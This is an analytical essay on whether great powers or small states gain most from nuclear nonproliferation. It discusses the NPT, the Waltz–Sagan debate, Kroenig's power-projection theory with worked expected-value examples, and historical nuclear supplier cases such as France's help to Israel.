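# The argument that great powers, not small states, gain most from nonproliferation

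## Who is said to gain when nuclear weapons do not spread

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, mainly through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Defenders of this unequal arrangement usually argue that the states without nuclear weapons gain most from it, because the same ban binds their neighbours. A rival argument holds that great powers gain most. On this view, a state that can send armies abroad has much more to lose than one that cannot when a possible target acquires even a few nuclear weapons.

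Nearly every country belongs to the treaty. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, counts 191 parties, with only Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea outside. Those four and the five states the treaty permits to have nuclear weapons are the world's nine nuclear powers. Nye (2022) recalls that in the early 1960s President Kennedy predicted at least 25 by the following decade. It is hard to say how much of the difference the treaty explains. Scheinman (2021) cautions that general judgments about why states do or do not build the bomb rest on a very small sample, because so few have built it.

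### What each class of state promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it tests a weapon later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, India or Pakistan could join only by dismantling its weapons and placing its nuclear material under inspection. South Africa joined this way in 1991.

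The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the following duties for the two classes of states.

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | May not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
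| Inspections (Article III) | No duty to accept them | Must accept safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Civilian nuclear technology (Article IV) | Right to use it, and a duty to help others gain access | The same |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

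Article VI is the most weakly worded of these duties, since it sets no deadline and requires negotiation but not results. Scheinman recounts that the non-nuclear-weapon states insisted on adding it late in the drafting to balance their own pledge. Hanson reads it as a promise by the nuclear-weapon states to disarm eventually. In the treaty's "grand bargain", as Hanson calls it, other states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for that promise and civilian technology.

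Other clauses also favour the five nuclear-weapon states. No amendment can pass unless all five vote for it. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but only North Korea has done so. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the members had to decide whether to extend it, and this gave the non-nuclear-weapon states leverage. They gave this up in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for what Hanson considers a few concessions. Some non-nuclear-weapon states, she writes, have since regretted it. The legal scholar Goldblat writes that the non-nuclear-weapon states carry the main burden of the treaty.

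The complaint is still current. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest conference to review the treaty ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. A sentence about Iran was an important cause of the deadlock. Hanson, writing as the conference met, attributed the deeper strain to the failure to disarm.

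### The defence from the neighbour's bomb

An unequal bargain can still be good for the side that gives up more. Two rival states without the bomb might each like to be the only one to have it. But if one builds it, the other will probably follow, and then each has paid for an arsenal and lives within range of the other's. A treaty that binds both, with inspectors to catch cheating, spares them that outcome. The trade looks even better for a state too poor to build a bomb, since it gives up an option it could not have used and avoids having a nuclear-armed neighbour it could neither match nor deter.

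In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, the political scientist Joseph Nye, who had chaired the White House group on nonproliferation under President Carter, was asked why states should renounce the bomb while the superpowers kept adding to their own stocks. He said a number of states do so because they want a system for "keeping their neighbors non-nuclear" and inspectors to confirm it. He considered worry about the superpowers' arsenals partly symbolic, but worry about a neighbour's practical. Nye had seen this practical worry in South America. When West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants that could yield weapons-grade material, Argentina felt it had to keep up and pressed ahead with a plant of its own.

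This is a good explanation of why states join, but it does not show that they gain *most*. Nye did not say they do, and in the same answer he warned that support for the treaty would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing about their own weapons. To show that they gain most, the defence must also assume that a new nuclear power does less harm to a great power, which can deter it with its own arsenal, than to an unarmed neighbour. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

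Many supporters of the treaty make the more modest claim that everyone gains. According to *Fighting Proliferation*, the treaty's first two articles were based on the presumption that further spread endangered states with and without the bomb, through accidental war and through "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear power draws the large ones into a conflict. Nye returned to the subject after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and wrote that all countries would benefit more in the long term from a strong nonproliferation regime than from their own arsenals. Hanson, a critic of the nuclear-weapon states, grants that other states "would also benefit" from a treaty that clearly suited those five.

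Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, thinks it hardly matters how the gains are shared. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011) argues that nuclear weapons threaten civilisation itself, so an unfair arrangement is perfectly good if it prevents catastrophe. If the treaty does prevent catastrophe, that is a strong reason to keep it, but it doesn't show who gains most. Ford's own history also hints at a less high-minded motive. He observes that whoever first acquires a military advantage tries to keep it from others. His first examples are the Byzantines, who guarded the recipe for Greek fire, and the Vikings, who refused to let iron swords pass to the people they met in North America.

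### Why a few bombs might stop a large army

According to the rival argument, the advantage that a nuclear-armed great power keeps when nuclear weapons do not spread is *power projection*, the ability to send military forces into another state's territory and fight there. Its lead in nuclear weapons is not at issue, because a new nuclear state with ten warheads will not overtake it. Power projection is always relative to a target. A regional power may be able to invade one neighbour and nobody else, while the United States can fight on most continents. Power projection gives a government *freedom of action*, meaning that it can use or threaten force where it chooses without unacceptable risk.

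Deterrence can take that freedom away. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Waltz (1981) distinguishes it from defence, as the two are often confused. Defence dissuades an attacker by making the attack hard to carry out, while deterrence threatens punishment, which a state can inflict even if it cannot defend itself at all. Waltz words the threat as "Although we are defenceless, if you attack we will punish you". A country whose army would collapse within a month can still make that threat if it has a bomb and some way of delivering it.

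The number of bombs may matter little because even a small chance of losing a city can outweigh what a great power would gain by invading. Let G be the gain it expects from the invasion, L the loss it would suffer if a nuclear weapon struck one of its cities, and p the chance of such a strike. The invasion stops being worthwhile when p × L is greater than G. If the government considers L a hundred times as large as G, any chance above one in a hundred is enough. Waltz reaches the same conclusion. He writes that once leaders are asking whether they would lose one city or two, or two or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them.

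The great power's own arsenal affects p rather than G or L, and it does so in two ways. First, the great power may be able to destroy the small state's arsenal before anyone can use it, so the small state needs some weapons that would survive a first attack. Waltz thought this easy to arrange because bombs can be small and light, and even a poor state can hide them, move them around or send them across a border by truck. Second, a small state that uses a bomb against a nuclear superpower invites its own destruction, so its threat is believable mainly when it has little left to lose. Waltz replied that a state fighting for its own territory will usually care more than the state that wants to take it.

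A small arsenal should therefore work best against invasion and the overthrow of a government, and much less well against limited uses of force. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis by threatening a limited conventional success, provided that, among other conditions, it has an operation that would work while staying below the level at which it fears escalation. If that is right, an opponent's small arsenal limits a great power's freedom of action but does not eliminate it.

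Waltz saw few such limits. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg in The National Interest, quotes his later speculation that if Washington had thought in 1990 that Iraq might have a few bombs, it would have had to handle the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. Trachtenberg counters with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He believes that without a settlement, the United States would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though its government thought some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire.

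### The debate between Waltz and Sagan

Most of the scholarly argument about the spread of nuclear weapons has been about whether it makes the world as a whole safer, rather than which states gain from preventing it. The best-known exchange is between Waltz and Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, a book first published in 1995 that grew out of Waltz's 1981 paper.

Waltz argues that "more may be better" if nuclear weapons spread slowly. In his view, wars often begin because each side expects to win with losses it can bear, and the outcome of a conventional war is hard to predict. With nuclear weapons, the worst outcome is easy to predict, and misjudging the exact balance of forces no longer matters much. Large gains become too dangerous to fight for, and small ones are not worth the risk. A state that can deter its enemies also has less need to seize territory for protection.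 Waltz adds that the bomb had not led its newer owners into military adventures.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replies that "more will be worse". The military organisations that control the weapons do not behave like the careful calculators of Waltz's theory. Officers may press for a preventive war before a rival's bomb is ready. They may leave their own weapons exposed, which tempts an enemy to strike first in a crisis. Weapons may also go off by accident. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design of the early 1990s was so unstable that a fall from a desk might have set it off. In the book's second edition, Sagan added that terrorists might get a weapon from an unstable state and use it without fear of retaliation.

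The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a fair warning about how harmful a single failure could be, but it leaves out the conventional wars that deterrence might prevent, some of which could be very large.

Trachtenberg thinks Sagan concedes too much by blaming bad management, since that implies a world of well-managed arsenals would be good, which Trachtenberg doubts. Wars often have no clear attacker to deter. Two governments in a dispute may each expect the other to back down, and the advantage then goes to whichever is more willing to risk disaster. He also points out that Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which would be surprising if the bomb simply made its owners cautious.

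That last disagreement matters a good deal for the non-nuclear neighbour. If the bomb makes its owner bolder, the neighbour is right to fear it, and the usual defence of the NPT is strong. If the bomb only deters attacks on its owner, the loser is whoever might have attacked, which is not usually a small neighbouring state.

Waltz and Sagan debated the total effect of the spread of nuclear weapons, not how that effect differs between states. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002) describes the argument up to then as a contest over whether the stabilising or the destabilising effects are stronger. Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, criticises both camps for leaving out whether the spread of nuclear weapons threatens some states more than others, and argues that it is worse for states able to project power over the new nuclear state. Knowing the total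 effect would not show which states gain or lose. For example, one more nuclear state might deter an invasion by a superpower but also raise the risk of an accident that kills people in a third country.

### Three meanings of "gain most"

Part of the quarrel over who gains most is a quarrel over what counts as a gain. The phrase has at least three meanings.

Nonproliferation can benefit a state by preserving its freedom of action, meaning its ability to use or threaten force against a country that would otherwise have had nuclear weapons. Only a state whose forces can reach that country can gain this way, so the benefit goes mainly to great powers and to regional powers with weak neighbours. Other states may not benefit, because a stronger state might use this freedom either to rescue a small state from invasion or to invade it.

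A second meaning of gain is *avoiding destruction*, a lower chance that nuclear war, accident or theft will kill a country's people. The usual defence is strongest here. Every state shares in this gain, though not equally. A small country may have more at stake than a distant superpower if one or two bombs could ruin it, a likely war is close by, and it has no arsenal or protector of its own.

The third is *gaining relative to rivals*. Two states can both benefit from nonproliferation while one improves its position against the other. Nye (1982), in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, noted that a common interest need not be an equal one. Some analysts argued at the time that the Soviet Union had more to fear from proliferation than the United States, because many of the likely new nuclear states, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, were close to Soviet territory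 and far from the United States. From this argument, someone concerned only with the superpower rivalry could conclude that Washington should let nuclear weapons spread.

The three can conflict even within a single pair of states. Suppose that neither India nor Pakistan had built the bomb. If Sagan is right about the dangers, the people of both countries would be safer from nuclear destruction. India, the stronger of the two, would be freer to use its army against Pakistan. Pakistan would lack the weapon that Trachtenberg says the weaker of two rivals will want in order to offset the other's advantage. It could therefore be safer from nuclear war than it is today but in a weaker position in any dispute with India.

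## Kroenig's argument that the bomb constrains strong states

Matthew Kroenig, then a political scientist at Georgetown University, built a theory around the first of these gains, freedom of action. He began by asking, in *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), why a government would ever help another get nuclear weapons. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010), a talk about his book of the same name, gives the plainest version of the theory. Kroenig has elsewhere called proliferation a grave threat to international peace and security, and his theory is about which states have the most to fear from it.

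### Who counts as powerful

In Kroenig's theory, a state is powerful if it could invade the country that might acquire the bomb. In his example of Iran, the powerful states are the United States and perhaps some states in the region. Every other country counts as weak relative to Iran, no matter how rich it is or how strong it is against other countries.

Kroenig counts a state as able to project power over a target only if it has the "ability to fight a full-scale, conventional, military, ground war" on the target's territory. Chappell (2021) quotes this definition in *Literature Review*, a chapter of a book on how states respond to proliferation, and thinks it is a mistake to exclude states that can only bomb the target. Chappell points to Israel's air raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 and to the American air campaign against Serbia in 1999.

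Israel shows why the definition of a powerful state matters. It could hardly fight a full-scale ground war in Iran, so the strict test classes it as weak, and the theory predicts that it should mind an Iranian bomb less than the United States does. Yet few governments have sounded more alarmed. Chappell cites an Israeli defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, who warned of Iran's "apocalyptic messianic ambition". If air power counted, Israel would qualify as powerful and the theory would predict its alarm. But the theory would attribute that alarm to Israel no longer being able to risk air raids, whereas Ya'alon seemed to fear destruction.

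### The five costs

In Kroenig's view, the spread of nuclear weapons hurts great powers mainly by taking away their option to intervene. It also weakens coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to change another state's behaviour, because a threat to invade a nuclear state is hard to believe. This could be the bigger loss, since a successful threat gets a great power what it wants without a war. A weak state loses neither option, because it could not have invaded and nobody feared that it would.

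A new arsenal may also make its region less stable, and a state that can send troops there may be pulled into a resulting crisis. *Exporting the Bomb*, a review of Kroenig's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly by George Michael of the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, describes how the bomb could embolden its new owner to challenge a great power's interests nearby. The bomb can therefore keep a great power out of wars it would have chosen while its promises still oblige it to enter others, and a country with no army to send faces neither problem.

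Powerful states must then devote diplomatic, military and intelligence effort to stopping proliferation and watching new nuclear states. Kroenig says weak states can devote less because proliferation threatens them less. That reasoning is circular if it is meant to prove that proliferation threatens them less, so I would treat diverted effort as a result of the other constraints, not as a separate one. Recent American policy also fits poorly with the claim that powerful states divert this effort. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) complains that neither the 2025 National Security Strategy nor the National Defense Strategy that followed mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that Washington treats the problem as a minor part of dealing with China and Russia. Strategy papers are a poor guide to how spies and diplomats spend their time, but the omission is strange for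 the state Kroenig considers most threatened.

Finally, proliferation weakens a great power's alliances. Great powers offer protection partly to gain influence, and an ally with its own bomb needs that protection less. Allies may also doubt a protector whose own cities are at risk. Michael's review cites Charles de Gaulle's question of whether Washington would trade New York for Paris. Weak states have no protection to offer, so they have no such influence to lose. Kroenig argues that a great power relieved of the burden of protecting allies would also lose much of its power. Some scholars doubt that proliferation always weakens alliances. Phillips's doctoral dissertation, *Securing guarantees*, argues that it can strengthen a great power's commitments.

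Much of Kroenig's argument that nuclear proliferation spares weak states is true by definition. Weak states cannot lose the option of invading others or the loyalty of allies they protect, because they have neither. This makes the claim about freedom of action very hard to dispute, but it also means that the list of harms includes only those particular to powerful states. It leaves out harms such as radioactive fallout, which weak states could also suffer.

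A weak state may even benefit from proliferation. Suppose a small country fears a great power that dominates its region. Once a third country there has the bomb, the great power must act more carefully, and the small country gains some freedom to act without paying for a weapon. Kroenig says weak states benefit to the degree that proliferation constrains their stronger rivals. From this he predicts that governments will give nuclear help to the enemies of their enemies. Researchers can check this prediction against the record of suppliers such as France, China and Pakistan.

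### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate. Suppose a great power would gain 10 from an intervention and lose 4 in conventional fighting, which leaves it 6 ahead. The target then acquires a few nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike would cost the great power 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the intervention leads to nuclear retaliation, the expected result is:

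10 − 4 − 1,000*p*

Intervention has a positive expected value only if *p*, the chance of retaliation, is below 0.6%, so a target that can create even a 1% chance makes intervention not worth the risk. For a weak state, the expected value is zero both before and after the target gets the bomb, because it never had the option to intervene.

To compare the great power with a weak neighbour of the new nuclear state, one also has to count the harm from nuclear explosions, which Kroenig's five costs largely leave out. Suppose the great power would want to intervene in 20% of years and the bomb always deters it. It then loses a fifth of 6, or 1.2 a year. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the new arsenal leads to nuclear use or a nuclear accident, and suppose such an event would do harm of 200 to the great power and 5,000 to the neighbour. The great power loses 1.2 + 200*q* a year and the neighbour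 loses 5,000*q*. The two losses are equal when *q* is 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use or accident | Great power's yearly loss | Weak neighbour's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.025% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 50 |

If the chance, *q*, is below 0.025%, the great power loses more and Kroenig's ranking holds. Above that, the neighbour loses more, and the gap soon becomes very large. So two people could agree with everything Kroenig says about intervention and still disagree about who gains most from nonproliferation, because they estimate *q* differently.

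The historical record doesn't settle how high the risk is. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years, with no accidental nuclear explosion and no use in war since 1945. If each state had a 0.025% chance per year of such an event, the probability of seeing none in that time would be about 88%. If the yearly chance were ten times higher, the probability would still be more than 25%. New arsenals may also be riskier than old ones, as Sagan fears.

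The dividing line also depends on how often the great power would want to intervene. If that is only 2% of years, the great power loses a tenth as much freedom of action, and the neighbour is worse off once *q* passes 0.0025%. Kroenig's ranking is therefore most plausible for a great power that intervenes often.

Putting both countries on one scale is also a problem because a loss of 5,000 might stand for deaths or for the end of the neighbour as a working state. A small country could suffer fewer deaths than a large one and still lose a much greater share of what it has. Anyone who says that one state loses "more" has to choose between these measures, and the choice may change the ranking.

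### Would a small state use its bomb?

The threat of annihilation in retaliation is a good reason to think that *p* is low. In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) concluded that American conventional and nuclear forces should deter attacks by "rogue states" (mainly North Korea, Iran and Iraq), though they allowed that deterrence might fail.

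Their conclusion is more reliable for a surprise attack than for the last days of a government with little left to lose. *Nuclear Weapons 60 Years On* (2005) quotes Douglas Holdstock of the campaigning organisation Medact, who thought North Korea very unlikely to use its weapons until the United States attacked it directly. If he is right, a surprise attack by North Korea is very unlikely, but anyone planning to invade it faces the deterrent that Kroenig describes.

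So *p* depends on what the great power is trying to do. If an invasion to overthrow the government carries a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation, its expected result, using the figures above, is a loss of 44. A limited raid might gain only 3 and lose 1 in conventional fighting, but if the chance of retaliation is 0.1%, its expected result is still a gain of 1. However, the government under attack decides for itself whether its survival is at stake, and it may mistake a raid for the start of an invasion.

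American officials have worried about this constraint. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) quotes Walter Slocombe, a senior defence official under President Clinton, who warned that without missile defences, aggressors might think they could threaten American cities and so coerce the United States into failing to meet its commitments. Robert Joseph, who worked on counterproliferation at George W. Bush's National Security Council, says in The New Republic's *Offensive Line* that an adversary with long-range missiles could hold American and allied cities hostage and "thereby deter us from intervention". Both men were arguing for missile defence, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, but the danger they chose to stress was a loss of American freedom of action. This is decent evidence of what officials feared, but it doesn't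 show that a small arsenal would have stopped them.

Kroenig's later work complicates his theory. According to Law & Liberty's review of one later book, he argues that nuclear advantages give a state more influence even after it has a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back. If so, a great power with thousands of warheads should have an edge over a state with ten. This is compatible with his theory, because the great power could still be freer against a state with no bomb. But the more superiority matters, the less a few bombs can limit the great power's freedom.

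### Missile defence and strikes on the arsenal

A great power might try to regain its freedom of action by shooting down the missiles or destroying the weapons before anyone can launch them.

A RAND study quoted in The New Republic calls missile defence "not simply a shield but an enabler of U.S. action". In the worked example, if a defence stops nine missiles in ten, the intervention is worthwhile as long as the chance of a launch is below 6%, compared with 0.6% without a defence.

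Powell finds that missile defence would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make a small nuclear state more likely to back down in a crisis. But it could also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder. Suppose intervening in a crisis carries a 5% chance of a launch. Without a defence, the great power stays out and runs none of that risk, but with one it intervenes and accepts a 0.5% chance of losing a city. This is a sensible choice by its own reckoning, even though it puts its people in more danger than before.

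Glaser and Fetter doubted that a limited defence would restore much of Washington's leeway. They thought that any state able to build long-range missiles could also build countermeasures to defeat the interceptors then under development. That technical judgment dates from 2001 and may be outdated. Their other reason, which has held up better, was that leaders would be unsure even of a defence that worked and would still worry about their cities.

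A state can also deliver a bomb without a missile. Glaser and Fetter estimate that a well-planned operation to smuggle a weapon into the United States would have at least a 90% chance of success. That seems to support Waltz, who thought even a poor state could send a bomb across a border by truck. But Glaser and Fetter also explain why a smuggled bomb makes a poor deterrent. To deter anyone, the state must reveal that the weapon is there, which helps the other side find it. The state must also trust its agents to detonate the bomb only on orders, and if it has just one or two bombs, it can hardly risk losing one. A missile kept at home avoids these problems, so missile defence would still have some value.

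Striking the arsenal first would have to succeed almost perfectly, though it looks more promising at first because Glaser and Fetter expected small missile forces to be highly vulnerable to an American attack. If the small state has ten weapons and the great power has a 90% chance of destroying each, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each, that figure is almost 10%. The intervention is then worthwhile only if the chance that a surviving weapon is fired and hits its target is below about 6%, which seems optimistic for a government already under nuclear or conventional attack. Adding a defence that stops nine missiles in ten raises that limit to about 60%, so a great power that is very good at both striking and missile defence could recover most of its freedom of action. These figures are also based on each weapon's survival being independent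 of the others, but in practice one undiscovered storage site could hold several.

Glaser and Fetter think a state with such a vulnerable arsenal would feel less pressure to fire early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, than people often fear. A few missiles could not destroy America's nuclear forces, so firing them first would not protect the small state from retaliation. Only a government that valued the damage for its own sake would have reason to do it, and they expect such governments to be extremely rare.

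### The weak state next door

Kroenig's category of weak states doesn't account for distance. Neither Portugal nor Kuwait could invade Iran, so the theory puts them in the same group, even though a missile from Iran could reach Kuwait within minutes.

The five costs leave out the direct harm of a nuclear attack, for which distance matters most. Most of the likeliest nuclear wars Holdstock listed in *Nuclear Weapons 60 Years On* were regional, such as one between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. He said any of them could kill millions and cause widespread fallout. Michael's review cites the strategist Fred Iklé's observation that many developing states might collapse after losing one or two major cities. Michael adds that nuclear terrorism could strike weak states as well as powerful ones.

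A nuclear-armed state's neighbour can suffer even if no weapon is used. Kroenig counts regional instability as a harm to the outside powers it draws in, but the crisis often takes place on a weak state's territory. The neighbour may also lose outside protection, because the "commitments" that Slocombe worried about were promises to defend other countries. If a nuclear-armed aggressor can deter the United States from keeping such a promise, the country it had promised to defend may lose its independence, while the United States loses some freedom of action.

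One state's pursuit of a bomb also puts pressure on others to build their own. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* says that Iran's steady progress towards a weapon creates such pressure in the Middle East, especially in Saudi Arabia. The usual defence of the NPT is that it spares its members the expense of responding in this way.

None of this refutes the claim that weak states keep their freedom of action, since they had little to lose. Kroenig is surely right that weak states "aren't threatened in the same way", but his conclusion that proliferation is *more threatening* to powerful states doesn't follow, because the different threat that weak states face could be larger. His theory works best for weak states that are far from the new nuclear power. Portugal, for example, has little to fear from an Iranian bomb and no plans that the bomb would disrupt. For Kuwait,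 much depends on whether it fears Iran more than it fears the great powers that an Iranian bomb would constrain.

### The prediction about Russia, China and Iran

Kroenig used the theory to forecast that Russia and China would remain reluctant to cooperate against Iran's nuclear programme. In 2010 this reluctance puzzled American officials. Some blamed commercial interests, others thought the two governments had not grasped the danger, and the working assumption was that both would eventually cooperate. Kroenig thought they were less threatened because they were middle powers with limited spheres of influence, for which an arsenal in a distant region was no great danger. He thought they might even welcome a nuclear-armed Iran because it would constrain the United States. He concluded that Washington had to either prepare to live with an Iranian bomb or stop the programme itself.

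The description of Iran as distant suits China better than Russia, which faces Iran across the Caspian Sea. According to Nye, some analysts had thought that nearness made the Soviet Union more exposed than the United States. Russia fits the theory only if it could no longer project power over Iran. Kroenig does seem to believe that Russia's reach had shrunk, since Michael's review reports his view that Russia became more willing to give nuclear help to countries such as Iran as its ability to project power declined.

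Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) quotes Kroenig as writing that China was probably growing more worried about proliferation in distant regions as it modernised its forces and began to think about using them abroad. The forecast about Iran therefore depends on China's military reach. If China could land an army in the Gulf, it should worry about an Iranian bomb much more than it did in 2010.

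Kroenig's forecast that some states will mind proliferation less than others is hard to refute. Brookings cites worsening American relations with Russia and China as a reason for pessimism about nonproliferation, since both had often been American partners in it. Their help does not contradict Kroenig, who could reply that they still cared less than the United States did. Evidence that either had pushed harder than the United States to stop Iran would count against him.

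Chappell sees a wider gap in the theory. Kroenig expects a power-projecting state to feel threatened by every new nuclear programme within its reach, yet the United States did not use force against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 or Iran in 2015. Chappell attributes this to leaders' beliefs about the other government's intentions. Kroenig can fairly answer that a government may dislike losing an option and still think that keeping it is not worth a war.

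But Chappell's point also suggests another reading of the Iranian case. Iran was hostile to the United States and on much better terms with Russia and China. One could therefore have made Kroenig's forecast without considering armies, simply by assuming that governments oppose the bomb only for their enemies. Kroenig has tested the two theories against each other. The Iranian case fits both, so distinguishing them requires a case where their predictions differ, such as a friendly country that the great power could invade.

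## France, China and Pakistan as nuclear suppliers

If the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states and can help weak ones, we would expect weak states to sometimes spread them on purpose, and several governments have. Their choices also help distinguish Kroenig's theory from the simpler idea that governments oppose nuclear weapons only in the hands of their enemies.

Kroenig derives three hypotheses from the theory. The weaker a state is relative to a possible recipient, the more likely it is to help, since it has less freedom of action to lose. A state is also more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy. A state that depends on a superpower for protection is less likely to help, because superpowers oppose the bomb almost everywhere and it has a lot to lose by defying them. George Michael's review of Kroenig's book gives the example of Argentina, a member of an American-led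 defence treaty, which in 1985 considered supplying Libya with plants for extracting plutonium but dropped the plan under American pressure.

### Fourteen transfers in half a century

Kroenig tested these hypotheses in his 2009 article in the American Political Science Review. He counted only *sensitive nuclear assistance*, which his companion article *Importing the Bomb* (2009) defines as helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping with plants that can make such material. These plants enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. Reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles do not count. Kroenig included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it.

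By 2000, twelve countries had received such help, some of them from more than one supplier.

| Supplier | Recipients, with the year help began |
|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |
| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
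| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |

France, China and Pakistan were the suppliers in eleven of the fourteen supplier-recipient pairs. Any statistical finding about why states become nuclear suppliers therefore rests largely on the behavior of these three governments.

The 2009 study covers the years 1951 to 2000. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary by the graduate training programme that supported Kroenig's research, the possible suppliers were the nuclear states and others that had mastered part of the nuclear fuel cycle, and the possible recipients were all non-nuclear states. Almost none of these pairs had a transfer in any given year, and ordinary regression can underestimate the chance of such rare events. Kroenig cites work by Gary King and Langche Zeng on a form of logistic regression that corrects for this.

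He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, in the ways his three hypotheses predict, and that the data did not support economic explanations. IGERT's summary is that states sometimes supply for money, but not when doing so would undermine their own security. Good Authority adds that NPT members were less likely to supply. The treaty may have restrained them, or states with no wish to supply may have been more willing to join. France and China did not join until 1992.

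Prices, as well as the regression, are evidence against economic need as the motive. Kroenig notes that recipients often paid little or nothing, whereas suppliers desperate for cash would probably have charged a lot.

A test based on national income would miss that rich countries can want export orders too. France in the 1970s was rich and had a nuclear industry with plants to sell. Eliza Gheorghe, writing in International Security in 2019, offers a rival theory in which suppliers compete mainly for market share and buyers play them off against each other. The great powers then try to limit what anyone can sell, and they succeed less often when they are too hostile to each other to cooperate. Seven states got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, but only two did between 1975 and 1990, when relations between the superpowers were better.

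Several of the fourteen cases seem to fit Gheorghe's market explanation better than Kroenig's strategic one. West Germany and Italy both depended on American protection, which should have discouraged them, and West Germany had no obvious enemy in common with Brazil. France helped Egypt in 1980, two decades after it began helping Israel partly to constrain Egypt. Kroenig can correctly reply that his hypotheses concern probabilities, so a few exceptions don't refute them, but a few exceptions are a large share of only fourteen cases.

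Gheorghe argues that only great powers try to block nuclear sales because only they have the economic and military means. Great powers may therefore lead the effort against proliferation because they are the most able to stop it, rather than because they have the most to gain from stopping it.

### France and Israel

French help to Israel is Kroenig's strongest example. French ministers agreed to help in 1957, when Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and plans for a small research reactor. Charles de Gaulle returned to power the next year, and the help continued under him. By 1965, according to Kroenig, France had built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967.

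France was fighting Algerian rebels supported by Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israel also saw Nasser as its main enemy. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a report of a talk by Kroenig, says the French saw an Israeli bomb as a way to constrain Nasser's ambitions in the region. In his review of Kroenig's book, the historian Alex Wellerstein is generally wary of using statistical models to explain political choices, but he thinks the theory works exceptionally well here. French archives are open, so historians can see who made the decisions and why, and the record appears to support Kroenig's argument.

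The Algerian motive fits the dates less well. Wellerstein describes Egypt as a direct threat to French security because of its actions in Algeria, but that threat was much smaller after Algeria became independent in 1962. France kept helping Israel for another three years, and Israel had no bomb until five years after the war. Algeria may explain why France started helping, but France must have had another reason to continue.

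It is also doubtful that France was "weak" relative to Israel in Kroenig's sense. French troops landed in Egypt during the Suez crisis in 1956, so France could fight in the eastern Mediterranean, at least with allies. France probably cared little about losing the option to invade Israel because it had no wish to do so. If so, the case supports the hypothesis about shared enemies but offers little evidence for or against the one about weakness.

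Cohen and Burr (2015) report that the American government did not learn of Dimona until the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv. In November an official of the French atomic energy commission assured the Americans that his organisation was not helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls this a deliberate effort to mislead, although it was literally true, because Dimona was not a *power* reactor. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, French officials did not publicly admit until 1986 that France had helped build the reprocessing plant.

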